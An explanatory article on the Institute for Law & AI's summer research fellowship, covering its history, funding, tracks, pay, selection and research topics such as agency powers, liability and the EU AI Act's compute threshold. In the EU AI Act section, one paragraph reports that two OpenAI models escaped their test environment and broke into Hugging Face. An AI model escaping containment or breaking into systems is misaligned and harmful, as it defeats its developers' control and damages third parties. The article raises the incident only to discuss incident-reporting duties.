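# The Institute for Law &amp; AI's Summer Research Fellowship since 2024

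## The institute and the origins of the fellowship

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent think tank, runs the Summer Research Fellowship, a paid programme for law students, practising lawyers and academics. Fellows spend a summer (ten weeks in the current edition) researching legal questions that artificial intelligence raises, and each has a mentor. Applicants choose among three tracks: US Law & Policy, EU Law, and Legal Frontiers, which develops new legal ideas for future AI instead of applying existing law. Applications for the 2027 edition are open until 29 January 2027.

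The fellowship has been run under LawAI's name since 2024, but it began when the institute was called the Legal Priorities Project (LPP). LPP had organised a first summer fellowship by August 2020, when AI was one of four subjects it worked on.

### Harvard beginnings

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) came out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in the autumn of 2018, according to the post that introduced the project to the public in August 2020. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out where money and careers do the most good. LPP's founders applied this approach to their own discipline and asked which problems legal scholars should work on. Christoph Winter, who then held posts at Harvard and at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, led the project. The other founders were Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett.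 By August 2020, they had raised two rounds of money from the donor Ben Delo, registered a US charity and hosted a seminar at Harvard Law School.

Accounts of the founding date differ, probably only because of different views of what counts as a founding. LawAI traces its roots to 2019, when Winter and Martínez met at Harvard and launched LPP with help from others. The wiki on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives 2020 in its entry *Institute for Law and AI*. LPP once dated its "inception" to late 2019, and it launched publicly the following summer. Its first US tax filing is for 2020, when it spent about $50,000.

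Longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is among the most important things people can do now, shaped the early programme of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP). LPP's four areas were the governance of advanced AI, risks from synthetic biology, extreme climate change, and the design of institutions and their decision-making. In its report on 2022, when it had the equivalent of about six full-time staff, LPP described experimental studies of how people in different countries view legal protection for future generations, a survey of biosecurity experts, and a writing competition on how cost-benefit analysis should treat catastrophic risks, with prizes of up to $30,000.

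The early fellowships followed the same agenda. One 2021 fellow, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, explored ways to represent future generations in American democracy, and later won the writing competition with a paper inspired by that summer. Another, José Jaime Villalobos, began a study of long-term impact litigation and later joined the staff. LPP's list of training and outreach work for 2022 does not include a summer fellowship. Its main programme that year was a one-week Summer Institute in Oxford for 35 law students and graduates.

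### The turn to AI and the new name

LPP explained its change of direction in the same annual report, published in May 2023. Several of its reasons concerned AI. Recent breakthroughs had led its researchers to expect transformative AI sooner (AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution). ChatGPT and its successors had made lawyers and policymakers more willing to take the subject seriously. Specialists also increasingly agreed on measures that looked useful whatever happened, such as safety evaluations and the governance of compute, the specialised hardware and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. LPP thought it could supply the legal detail those measures needed.

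Two further reasons had little to do with AI. LPP believed it had already made much of the case for legal protection of future generations and expected diminishing returns from more work on it. It also reported that academics and policymakers had grown wary of longtermism since FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading patron of longtermist causes, collapsed in late 2022. LPP itself had received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, FTX's grantmaking arm, by July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry. That was several times what the entry records from any other funder. LPP did not give the loss of that patron as a reason for changing course, and there is no evidence that it was one, but its revenue fell by about a third the next year.

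In its current, shorter account, LawAI says that after looking at problems "ranging from pandemic preparedness to institutional design", the team became convinced that AI was the most pressing legal challenge of the time and saw a gap in rigorous legal research on it. This is compatible with the 2023 explanation but leaves out the awkward parts. The 2023 version is probably more reliable, since LPP wrote it while the change was under way, alongside a frank list of its own mistakes.

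The report also explains two features of the later fellowship: its emphasis on American law and the effort LawAI puts into training newcomers. LPP reasoned that if transformative AI was coming soon, a US company would probably build it, so US rules mattered most. LPP's main bottleneck in 2022 was a shortage of senior legal researchers who already knew its subject. It advertised one visiting and three permanent senior posts, received 79 applications and hired one person, Matthijs Maas. Many of the other applicants were well qualified, but most were too new to LPP's priorities for it to offer them much. A summer of supervised research is one way to familiarize candidates with those priorities.

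LawAI's own history gives no date for the change of name, but it most likely happened in the autumn of 2023. LPP recruited its 2023 fellows under the old name, with a deadline of 6 July. Maas's *Advanced AI governance* (2023), a literature review dated November 2023, has "Institute for Law & AI" on its title page. It also cites an October 2023 report as the institute's, though at an address on LPP's old website. The change could have come a little later if LawAI relabelled reports it had already issued. When LawAI advertised the 2024 fellowship, with a February deadline, it described itself as "formerly the Legal Priorities Project". The charity's legal name did not change, and ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* page, which collects the organisation's US tax filings, still has the old name in the filing for 2024.

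### The 2023 edition

The direct model for today's programme is LPP's 2023 summer fellowship, the last it ran under its own name and the first in this line devoted to AI. The call for applications, Legal Priorities Project's *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* (2023), offered $10,000 for 8 to 12 weeks of remote work between July and October, or about $830 to $1,250 a week. The work was full-time with flexible hours, and students whose classes resumed before the end could finish part-time. Each fellow was to lead one research project on a topic from LPP's list, with help from its researchers.

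Eligibility was narrower than it is now. LPP wanted graduate law students, doctoral candidates and postdocs working in law, along with students entering the last year of a five-year law degree, and did not mention practising lawyers. Applicants sent a CV and short answers to four questions, then had one or two brief online interviews.

LPP framed the programme around existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Fellows would study "how the law can help to mitigate existential risks from artificial intelligence". The first question on the application form was how well applicants knew the existing debate about such risks, and the second was why they wanted to work on them. Applicants did not need previous expertise in AI, but they had to be willing to engage with existential risk. LPP's scope had once been wider, and in exceptional cases it would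 still consider proposals on existential risk in its other areas. The language has since softened. The 2024 call was about "risks from transformative artificial intelligence", and in the 2027 call for the US track, LawAI writes of making advances in AI "beneficial and safe for society" and does not mention existential risk.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended a grant of $75,000 to LPP for the fellowship, enough to cover seven stipends of $10,000. Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc* page, compiled from tax filings, lists the same sum for the same purpose under 2024, but from the Good Ventures Foundation. The difference in year may only reflect the timing of payments and filings.

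A commenter on the EA Forum complained about the deadline. The commenter had passed the call to a friend at law school, who replied that students at good schools settle their summer plans well before late June, so few could commit to two or three months of full-time work starting in July. The commenter thought LPP was shrinking its pool of applicants and perhaps lowering its quality, and recalled that LPP had done much the same the previous summer, when it announced its writing competition in June with a July deadline. The commenter acknowledged that whoever was funding these projects might be at fault.

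LPP agreed with the criticism and said it had known about the US calendar when it went ahead. It attributed the late date to several factors, some outside its control. Because the announcement came so late, the funder had agreed to pay only if LPP found suitable applicants, so LPP risked only some time spent on advertising. Students outside the United States could also apply, and a successful summer would make it easier to secure early funding for the next one. By the time it replied, LPP had received 864 applications, 122 of them from the US, and was optimistic as a result.

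Despite the delay, LPP received many applications. The numbers don't fully address the commenter's worry about American students who never applied, at a time when LPP was trying to shift its research towards American law. LPP did not say whether late funding contributed to the delay, though it had shortened the preparation time for the 2022 Summer Institute, when money for the September event arrived only in late April. LPP seems to have accepted the commenter's point, since it closed applications for the 2024 fellowship on 16 February while keeping the stipend, length and remote format the same.

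### LawAI today

The institute is now several times larger than it was when it designed the fellowship. LPP began 2023 with the equivalent of fewer than seven full-time staff. According to LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, headcount rose from 20 to 28 during 2025, and the institute planned to increase it by half in 2026. Winter, now an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, is still the director. O'Keefe, who previously led a policy team at OpenAI, is director of research, and Mackenzie Arnold heads US policy. The two main offices are in Washington, close to Congress, and in Cambridge, within reach of officials in London and Brussels.

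LawAI divides its research among three teams, and the fellowship's tracks match them:

- **US Law and Policy** works on current American debates. It studies what powers regulators have and what powers they would need, how liability and insurance law will deal with harm from AI, and how governments might regulate compute. LawAI considers compute a promising target because, compared with data and algorithms, it is easy to detect, to measure and to withhold, and because few companies control its supply.
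- **EU Law** concentrates on the parts of the EU's AI Act that govern general-purpose models, and on how the EU will enforce them. Winter advised the European AI Office on the safety chapter of the code of practice that accompanies those rules, and the team is publishing a legal commentary on them with the University of Cambridge.
- **Legal Frontiers** looks further ahead. Its best-known proposal is law-following AI, the idea that developers should design AI agents to refuse actions that break the law. A newer line of work concerns how governments and the companies they regulate could use AI to automate parts of governance.

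Much of this concerns frontier AI, a term that recurs in LawAI's material and means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

LawAI presents the fellowship as part of its purpose rather than a sideline to its research. It argues that AI raises too many legal problems for any one organisation to handle, and that a field that relies on a single source of advice would cope badly as new laws and questions arise. In early 2026 it added a winter fellowship.

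Most of the money that made this growth possible came in one year. The figures below up to 2024 are from the filings that ProPublica collects, and the 2025 figure is LawAI's own.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.16 million | $0.05 million | $0.11 million |
| 2021 | $0.75 million | $0.44 million | $0.41 million |
| 2022 | $1.46 million | $1.14 million | $0.73 million |
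| 2023 | $0.96 million | $1.12 million | $0.23 million |
| 2024 | $7.85 million | $2.06 million | $6.02 million |
| 2025 | – | $5.1 million | – |

At the end of 2023, LawAI had enough reserves for less than three months at that year's rate of spending, which may help to explain why that summer's fellowship had depended on one funder's conditional offer. A year later, its reserves would have covered nearly three years at the 2024 rate. Staff costs made up about 71% of the $5.1 million LawAI spent in 2025. The rest, roughly $1.5 million, covered events, offices, contractors and fellows' pay. LawAI does not report the fellowship's cost separately.

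Donations made up 98% of LawAI's revenue in 2024. LawAI says this support keeps it independent of commercial and political influence. Outsiders can only partly check this, because LawAI thanks "foundations and individual donors" in its annual report without naming them. The largest gift that Grantable lists for 2024, almost $5 million, came through the National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that manages giving accounts for other donors, so the filing does not show whose money it was.

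## Tracks, pay, location and selection

As LawAI's budget grew, it paid fellows more and gave them less choice about when and where they worked. In 2024, fellows received a flat $10,000 for 8 to 12 weeks of remote work. In 2027, a fellow on the US track who moves to Washington will receive $30,000 for ten fixed weeks.

The table shows the final terms of each edition. LawAI uses "remote-first" to mean that fellows work from home unless they choose to join staff at an office.

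| Edition and track | Deadline | Length and dates | Place | Weekly payment | Extras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, single call | 16 Feb 2024 | 8–12 weeks, June–October | Remote | $833–1,250 ($10,000 in all) | – |
| 2025 US | 24 Jan 2025 | 8–12 weeks from 27 May or 16 June | Remote-first | $1,500 | Week in Washington, 7–11 July |
| 2025 EU | 16 Feb 2025 | 8–12 weeks from 23 June or 4 August | Remote-first | €1,200 | Week in Cambridge or Brussels in August (LawAI's page has two different dates) |
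| 2025 Legal Frontiers | 23 Feb 2025 | 8–12 weeks, four start dates | Remote-first | $1,500 | Workshop in Cambridge, 7–8 August |
| 2026 US | 7 Feb 2026 | 10 weeks, 15 June–21 August | Remote-first | $1,500 | Week in Washington or Berkeley, 22–26 June; Summer Institute |
| 2026 EU | 7 Feb 2026 | 10 weeks, 29 June–4 September | Cambridge | €2,000, less if remote | Cambridge Forum, 18–23 August |
| 2026 Legal Frontiers | 7 Feb 2026 | 10 weeks | Remote-first | $1,500 (US) or €1,000 (EU), more in Cambridge | Workshop on Law-Following AI |
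| 2027 US | 29 Jan 2027 | 10 weeks, 14 June–20 August | Washington | $2,000 | $10,000 for relocation; Convening Week, 21–25 June |
| 2027 EU | 29 Jan 2027 | 10 weeks, 28 June–3 September | Cambridge | £1,000 | £7,000 for relocation; Convening Week, 5–9 July |
| 2027 Legal Frontiers | 29 Jan 2027 | 10 weeks, 14 June–20 August | Remote-first | $1,800 (US) or £1,000 (EU and UK) | Convening Week in Washington, 21–25 June; workshop in Cambridge |

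LawAI has replaced its 2026 pages for the US and Legal Frontiers tracks with the 2027 calls, so those two rows come mainly from other websites. The US terms are from Ogar (2025), *Institute for Law & AI's Summer Research Fellowship 2026 (US)*, published on Opportunity Desk, a site that advertises scholarships and fellowships. The Legal Frontiers terms are from *Research Fellow, Legal Frontiers (Summer 2026)*, a listing on the effective altruism movement's website that is labelled as AI-generated. The listing is weak evidence on its own, but LawAI offered the same rates in its call for a winter fellowship on the same track. It also offered winter fellows another €1,000 a week for living costs in Cambridge, which is probably the "additional support" in the summer listing.

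### How the terms changed

For 2024, LawAI issued a single call, *Announcing the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 Summer Research Fellowship*, addressed to law students and postdocs. For 2025, it issued separate calls for each track, addressed to professionals and academics as well as students.

LawAI changed the pay and deadlines for its 2025 fellowships while it was still advertising them. *Institute for Law & AI's Summer Research Fellowship 2025 (Stipend of $15,000)* (Ogar, 2024) announced the US track in November 2024 with a flat payment of $15,000 and a deadline of 15 January. LawAI later changed these to $1,500 a week and 24 January. *The Institute for Law & AI's Summer Research Fellowship (EU) 2025* (LatestLaws, 2025) listed a total of €12,000 and a deadline of 31 January for the EU track, which LawAI later changed to €1,200 a week and 16 February. Both lump sums equal ten weeks at the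 weekly rate, so the change favoured fellows who stayed longer. On the US track, fellows received $18,000 for twelve weeks and $12,000 for eight.

LawAI extended its application deadline again in 2026, from 30 January to 7 February. The later date appears for all three tracks in LawAI's *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* (2026), an advert placed nine days before the original deadline. Applicants for 2027 would be unwise to count on another extension. LawAI warns that it can't assess late applications, although it gave the same warning in earlier years.

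Fellows in 2025 had to work full-time for at least eight weeks, but they could choose between start dates, and students whose classes resumed before the end could finish part-time. LawAI would also consider exceptional candidates who could only work part-time over a longer period. In 2026, it replaced most of these options with a fixed ten-week programme and brought the EU track to its Cambridge office. The 2027 programme also lasts ten weeks, and LawAI now expects US fellows to spend them in Washington. It will change the dates only in exceptional circumstances. EU fellows may be able to stay up to five weeks longer, though LawAI will decide case by case whether their mentorship continues.

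In 2026, US fellows had a place at LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026*, a gathering of students, professionals and academics from 15 to 18 July, and EU fellows had one at the Cambridge Forum on Law and AI in August. LawAI's call no longer includes the Summer Institute, although *Institute for Law & AI Summer Fellowship 2027 (Stipend available)* (Ogar, 2026) still listed it as a benefit of the US track. The EU call no longer includes the Cambridge Forum. Only Legal Frontiers keeps its additional event, the workshop on law-following AI.

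LawAI now recruits much earlier than it did in 2023. Ogar's post is dated 31 August 2026, five months before the deadline and more than nine months before the fellowship starts. In 2023, applications closed in July, the same summer as the fellowship.

LawAI ran its first winter fellowship from 26 January to 8 May 2026, with fellows on all three tracks. The second, from 1 February to 9 April 2027, appears to be for EU law only and pays the same as the summer EU track.

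### What fellows earn

A fellow on the US track who relocates in 2027 will receive ten payments of $2,000, plus $10,000 for moving and housing, for a total of $30,000. One who already lives in Washington or has permission to work remotely should expect $20,000. A fellow on the EU track who relocates receives ten payments of £1,000, plus £7,000 for relocation, for a total of £17,000, and one who doesn't move receives £10,000. Legal Frontiers fellows receive $18,000 if they live in the US and £10,000 if they live in the EU or the UK. LawAI may pay more to those who work from its offices, but it specifies the extra amount only for the other tracks.

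Excluding relocation money, a US fellow's pay has risen from between $833 and $1,250 a week in 2024 to $2,000, an increase of 60% to 140% before adjusting for inflation. This is the fairest comparison because most of the relocation money will presumably go on rent that remote fellows didn't have to pay.

Pay for European fellows has risen less. *Institute for Law & AI's Summer Research Fellowship (EU Law) 2026* (Ogar, 2025) first advertised €1,000 a week, plus another €1,000 a week for living costs in Cambridge. LawAI later described this as €2,000 a week, with less for remote fellows. Ten weeks in Cambridge thus paid €20,000 in 2026. At about €1.15 to the pound, the £17,000 offered for 2027 is slightly less. Remote fellows on this track received €1,200 a week in 2025, and £1,000 is about the same or a little lower. Most of the increase since 2025 has gone to fellows in America and to those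 who relocate.

LawAI treats the relocation payment as taxable income, so fellows will usually keep less than the full amount. They don't have to submit receipts and can keep whatever they don't spend on housing. On the EU track, only fellows who move to Cambridge for the full ten weeks can get the payment. On every track, LawAI may raise the weekly payment for candidates with exceptional experience or qualifications.

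LawAI also changed its wording for the US track between 2026 and 2027. In 2027, fellows "participate" rather than "work", receive a "subsidy" rather than "compensation", and need "visa or immigration permissions" rather than "work authorization". LawAI dropped the word "Research" from the track's title as well. It doesn't explain the changes. They may have to do with how employment and immigration law treat trainees, but that is a guess.

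### Working in person

LawAI says much of the value of the US track comes from "being embedded within the team and the broader DC policy community". For the EU track, it cites connections with other fellows and daily contact with its staff and with the AI policy specialists who often visit the Cambridge office. It is plausible that working in person helps newcomers to a small field, who may learn as much from conversations as from their own projects, but LawAI has not published a comparison of remote and in-person fellows that would test this.

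The Convening Week gives every fellow some of this contact, including those who work remotely. LawAI pays for eligible travel, accommodation and meals. In 2025, when the week was called the "in-person week", US fellows met about six weeks after the first start date and three weeks after the second. Since 2026, LawAI has scheduled the US week for the second week of the programme, and the 2027 EU week is also in the second week, so fellows meet early in their projects.

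Speakers at the 2025 sessions included Helen Toner, interim director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and a former member of OpenAI's board, and Max Katz, a policy adviser in the US Senate. In its annual report, LawAI quotes an anonymous fellow from that year who called the week "one of the best weeks of my life". LawAI chose the quotation, and it praises a single week of a remote-first summer, so it is weak evidence about whether fellows need to be in the same city for all ten weeks.

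The move to offices will make the fellowship harder for some people to take up, such as parents and carers. LawAI decides requests to work remotely case by case, and gives family commitments as an example of a compelling reason. On the US track, however, it also considers the ability to attend in person when it selects law students, so a student who asks for an exception may be at a disadvantage. LawAI has no equivalent statement about professionals and academics, or about the EU track. For practising lawyers, the difficulty is taking ten weeks away from their jobs.

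Visas are another obstacle. LawAI did not mention them in its 2025 calls, since fellows could do nearly all the work from their own countries. For 2027, LawAI promises to make "every reasonable effort" to support sponsorship for US fellows, but these fellows must hold valid permission for the place where they will be based to take part.

The EU track has clearer visa terms, perhaps because its fellows have to come to the United Kingdom, where EU citizens no longer have an automatic right to work. An outside partner assesses each case for sponsorship, and the Home Office makes the decision. LawAI pays the application fee and the Immigration Health Surcharge, which gives visa holders access to the National Health Service. If the Home Office refuses, LawAI will arrange for the fellow to take part remotely, though the fellow would presumably lose the £7,000 for relocation. LawAI does not name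 the type of visa in its summer call, but it will probably use the Temporary Work (Government Authorised Exchange) route, as it does for the winter fellowship.

People who can't relocate can still apply to Legal Frontiers, which remains remote-first, but its subjects and entry requirements differ from those of the other two tracks.

### Who can apply

LawAI doesn't require earlier research on AI for any track, though it calls such experience desirable for the EU track. It accepts applicants from any country who have full professional fluency in English. Applicants can apply to more than one track by submitting a separate form for each.

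- **US Law & Policy:** Applicants need a strong understanding of the legal principles that bear on AI regulation in the US, from formal American legal study or comparable professional experience. LawAI gives an "incoming 1L" as an example. This usually means someone about to start the first year of an American law degree, so the requirement may be less strict than it sounds.
- **EU Law:** Applicants need a background in law, such as a degree, legal training or legal research. Experience of EU law is desirable but not required, and they don't need a qualification to practise in the EU. LawAI will also consider exceptional undergraduates in the final year of a law degree.
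- **Legal Frontiers:** Most successful applicants will have a strong legal background, but LawAI is open to exceptional candidates from fields such as computer science, economics, history, philosophy and psychology. They must be able to explain how their research could improve law and policy for advanced AI. Anyone who wants to do technical research has to find a qualified technical supervisor.

Compared with 2025, the 2027 requirements for legal knowledge are stricter on the US track and looser on the EU track. In 2025, LawAI welcomed US-track applicants from any country who wanted to apply their skills to American law. In 2026 it asked for a strong understanding of that law, and for 2027 it also specifies how applicants should have acquired it. EU-track applicants "ideally" had some experience of EU law in 2025 and needed a strong understanding of the relevant principles in 2026, but for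 2027 they need only a general legal background.

In early November 2026, LawAI advised EU applicants in its general FAQ that they should have legal experience in the EU, through study or work. By 28 November, it had changed this answer to match the EU call. Anyone who ruled themselves out because of the old answer can still apply until 29 January.

Legal Frontiers is less open to other disciplines than its list of fields suggests. LawAI also expects most successful applicants to show a deep understanding of law and public policy in the US, the EU or the UK, and waives this only in exceptional cases. An economist or computer scientist who has never worked on policy would therefore need LawAI to make two exceptions. The first winter call for this track did not require legal experience.

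### How LawAI selects fellows

Every applicant for 2027 starts with a form, which LawAI expects to take about 20 minutes on the US and Legal Frontiers tracks and 20 to 30 minutes on the EU track. LawAI considers EU forms as they arrive, so EU applicants have a reason to apply early. In 2025, LawAI asked for an academic CV and a form that took about 15 minutes.

The next stage is a recorded interview, which applicants complete in their own time without an interviewer. It takes about 20 minutes for the US and Legal Frontiers tracks and 30 for the EU track. LawAI wants to learn how applicants think about the development of AI and its implications for society, law and policy. On the EU track, it also asks about motivation and past research. The interview seems to have replaced the 2023 form's questions about existential risk with more neutral ones.

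In the November 2024 advert for the US track, Ogar described the same format, in which applicants watch recorded questions and film their replies, and added that LawAI was interested in how they reasoned and did not expect perfection. In its final 2025 calls, LawAI mentioned only an "exploratory interview" of about 30 minutes, so some tracks may have held the interview live that year.

Applicants who get through then speak to a member of the research staff about their interests, their goals and whether they suit the programme, and can ask questions. The interview lasts 30 minutes for the EU track, 30 to 45 for Legal Frontiers and 45 for the US track. LawAI calls the US one a "project interview", in line with the track's new name. Interviews used to be longer, taking 40 to 60 minutes on the US and EU tracks in 2025 and an hour in 2026. An applicant who completes every stage for 2027 will spend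 at most about an hour and a half on forms and interviews, compared with nearly two hours in 2026. The growing number of applicants may be one reason for the reduction.

LawAI aims to give US applicants a decision by mid-March and other applicants one by the end of March. In 2025, it reviewed applications on a rolling basis and set no decision date. The new timetable leaves successful applicants about eleven to thirteen weeks to find housing and, if necessary, obtain a visa. Applicants who need an earlier decision can request one on the application form. LawAI does not give individual feedback.

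In the EU call, LawAI says that it may use AI tools to support its review at any stage, but that a member of its team decides who progresses and who is selected. The call for the 2027 winter fellowship mentioned AI only for the initial screening. LawAI does not say what the tools do, for instance whether they rank candidates or only summarise their answers. Staff have less control over selection if they see only the applications that the software ranks highest. The US and Legal Frontiers calls contain no notice about using AI in the review.

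LawAI also has a referral programme, which was not part of the 2026 calls. It offers $1,000 to eligible people who recommend a successful candidate. On the EU track, the candidate must be accepted into the fellowship. On the other two tracks, the candidate must be "ultimately hired for one of our open positions", which probably means the same thing, though anyone seeking the payment may want to check the full terms.

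## Research topics and supervision

After LawAI chooses its fellows, each one settles on a topic with a mentor from the institute's research staff or affiliates. The topic must fit the priorities of the team that runs the track. LawAI does not name the mentors in its calls for applications or say there how often they meet their fellows.

### How fellows and mentors set a project

The basic arrangement has changed little since 2024. Fellows that year picked a research question with what LawAI then called a "supervisor" and spent most of their time on it, and the rest on colleagues' projects and career planning. In later calls, LawAI describes two ways to spend the summer. Some fellows write one long piece, such as a report or a law review article. Others do legal research for several staff-led projects, including advice to governments and companies. All fellows attend team meetings, occasionally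 present their work, and comment on the work of other fellows and staff.

Some of this work never becomes public. When a reader of the 2024 call asked whether there would be a compendium of results, LawAI replied that fellows might also write internal scoping papers or private pieces for specific readers.

Fellows' freedom to choose their work depends on the track. In 2027, US fellows will have "considerable discretion" over the form of their work, such as whether to write an article or a policy brief. LawAI promised EU fellows the same in 2026. But for 2027, it says that the EU team's priorities, which may shift, and the fellow's existing expertise will shape the topic and type of output. EU fellows can also join an existing project instead of designing one. This may already have been partly true in 2025, since one EU fellow from that year praised the review process for the team's legal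 commentary, a staff project. EU applicants who want to write a particular article should probably check first whether it fits the team's current work.

LawAI assigns mentors on the Legal Frontiers track. It has dropped the promise of discretion from that track's call for applications too, and asks applicants who strongly prefer one type of project to say so on the form.

The work on the US track seems to be the same even though LawAI has dropped the word "Research" from the track's title. LawAI now refers to a "project" instead of a "research plan", but it gives the same examples of what fellows might produce.

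Two of the three team leaders have changed titles since LawAI's annual report for 2025. Mackenzie Arnold, then director of US policy, is now managing director of US law and policy, according to LawAI's staff page *Mackenzie Arnold*. Arnold researches administrative law, agency decision-making and liability, which are also the main subjects of the US track. Cullen O'Keefe, then director of research, is now managing director of research and leads Legal Frontiers, according to LawAI's *Cullen O’Keefe*, a page recent enough to include a publication from November 2026. Emily Gillett led the EU Law team as interim director at the time of the annual report, which is still the latest evidence of who holds that post.

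### Topics in American law

US agencies can regulate only what statutes allow, and Congress wrote many of the relevant statutes long before frontier models existed. The US team therefore studies agencies' existing powers to make rules, demand information, monitor compliance and enforce the law. In July 2024, LawAI published a report by Charlie Bullock and four colleagues on existing powers over frontier AI.

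Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, an agency that uses an old statute to claim a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. A general phrase is not enough. If an agency used a broad power over unfair business practices to require a licence for every large AI model, developers would argue that licensing a whole industry is a major question on which Congress never clearly spoke. Requiring developers to share safety test results would be a more modest claim of power and probably easier to defend. Agencies also lost an advantage in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Bullock has studied what that means for AI regulation, according to his AI Frontiers author page, *Charlie Bullock*. A fellow could work out whether a particular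 rule proposed under a particular statute would survive in court.

A related subject is preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In 2025, the US team briefed congressional staff on a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation and questioned the legal basis of a leaked executive order aimed at state AI laws.

Courts can strike down a rule under the First Amendment's protection of free speech even if Congress clearly authorised it. Developers may argue that a model's output is speech, or that a duty to publish safety information forces them to speak. Courts are generally hardest on rules that depend on what someone says, and more lenient on duties to disclose plain facts about a product, so drafting matters a lot. In 2024, LawAI wanted fellows to study which proposals would best withstand such challenges and whether legislatures could adjust them in advance. The subject has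 no separate workstream today, though a fellow could presumably still propose it.

Liability law applies after harm has occurred, when a victim sues and a court decides who pays. LawAI sees an advantage in this because the court can fit the remedy to what happened. A developer that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to test its models more thoroughly beforehand, and an insurer can require safety procedures before it sells cover.

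Existing liability doctrines may fit AI badly. In a negligence case, the victim usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, which is hard when an autonomous agent does something its developer never predicted. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, removes the need to prove carelessness, but a court would first have to accept that building frontier AI is one. Lawsuits also deter too little if a disaster would cost many times what the developer is worth, because the developer couldn't pay the full damages. Lawyers call such a developer "judgment-proof". LawAI's *Research* page lists papers from 2026 on each of these problems, so a fellow who chose one would have recent work to build on.

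Compute appeals to regulators because a large data centre is hard to hide, governments can stop chip shipments at the border, and officials can count both chips and calculations. None of this is true of algorithms, which anyone can copy. The open questions for fellows are what compute thresholds can achieve and how to measure compute so that developers can't easily get around the rules.

After OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, several authors and policymakers proposed extra scrutiny, before release, of models trained with very large amounts of compute. At the time, such training needed a few large data centres, which governments could in theory watch. LawAI's own researchers doubt that this approach will last. In *Future frontiers for research in law and AI*, O'Keefe, Maas and Tay (2025) point out that developers now need less centralised compute to reach the frontier. They attribute this to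 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to better methods of training across many sites. They don't dismiss approval rules, however. People generally respect the requirement for a licence to drive, hunt or practise law, although governments can't easily stop anyone from doing these things without one. It is unclear whether AI developers would comply in the same way, and O'Keefe and his co-authors want more research on this.

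### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU team works on the AI Act. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai, writes that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate models (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

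The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The 2027 fellows will be the first whose whole summer falls after enforcement began, so they can study how the AI Office uses its powers as well as what the legal text allows. At least one earlier fellow worked on those powers before the Office had used them, according to the Tech Policy Press contributor page *Kathrin Gardhouse*.

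In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The incident raises the legal questions of when a developer must report such a break-in and whether that duty covers unreleased models. O'Keefe and his co-authors point out a similar gap in most policy proposals, which apply only once a company offers its model to outsiders.

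The team also studies national approaches and currently focuses on Germany. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, and many were slow to prepare. Gao reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact for market surveillance.

### A worked example: the 10^25 threshold

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. These developers must test their models for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Compute is the simplest available way to identify these models.

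Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. A developer whose model exceeds this threshold must notify the European Commission. It can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the developer.

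A common approximation for training compute is six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values) and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is 10% below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

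Besides the first training run, the total also includes computation used to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to one of the recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of the AI Act). If the developer of the smaller model used another 2 × 10^24 operations for this work, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25, which would put the model over the threshold.

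A developer could still stay below the threshold in legitimate ways. Better algorithms or cleaner data can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations. The developer can also let the model reason for longer when it answers questions, since calculations during use are not part of training. Spreading the training over many data centres would not lower the total, because the threshold is cumulative, but it could make the total harder for the AI Office to verify.

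A model below the 10^25 threshold can still face the extra duties. The Commission can designate it if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The threshold therefore mainly determines who has to make the first argument, rather than the outcome.

The figure is also becoming outdated. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that it dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and its online text of Article 51 still contains the old figure. Raising the threshold would exclude models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also exclude more of the efficient but capable models, so the Commission would have to rely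 more on designating models individually.

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the Commission "shall" adopt measures to amend the compute threshold as technology changes. A fellow could spend a ten-week project on whether this ever becomes a duty that the Commission breaches by doing nothing, and who could then take it to court. Another could work out what evidence the AI Office needs to designate a model below the threshold, or how to count synthetic data that another company's model produced. LawAI has already done some of the groundwork in a published report on the role of compute thresholds in AI governance.

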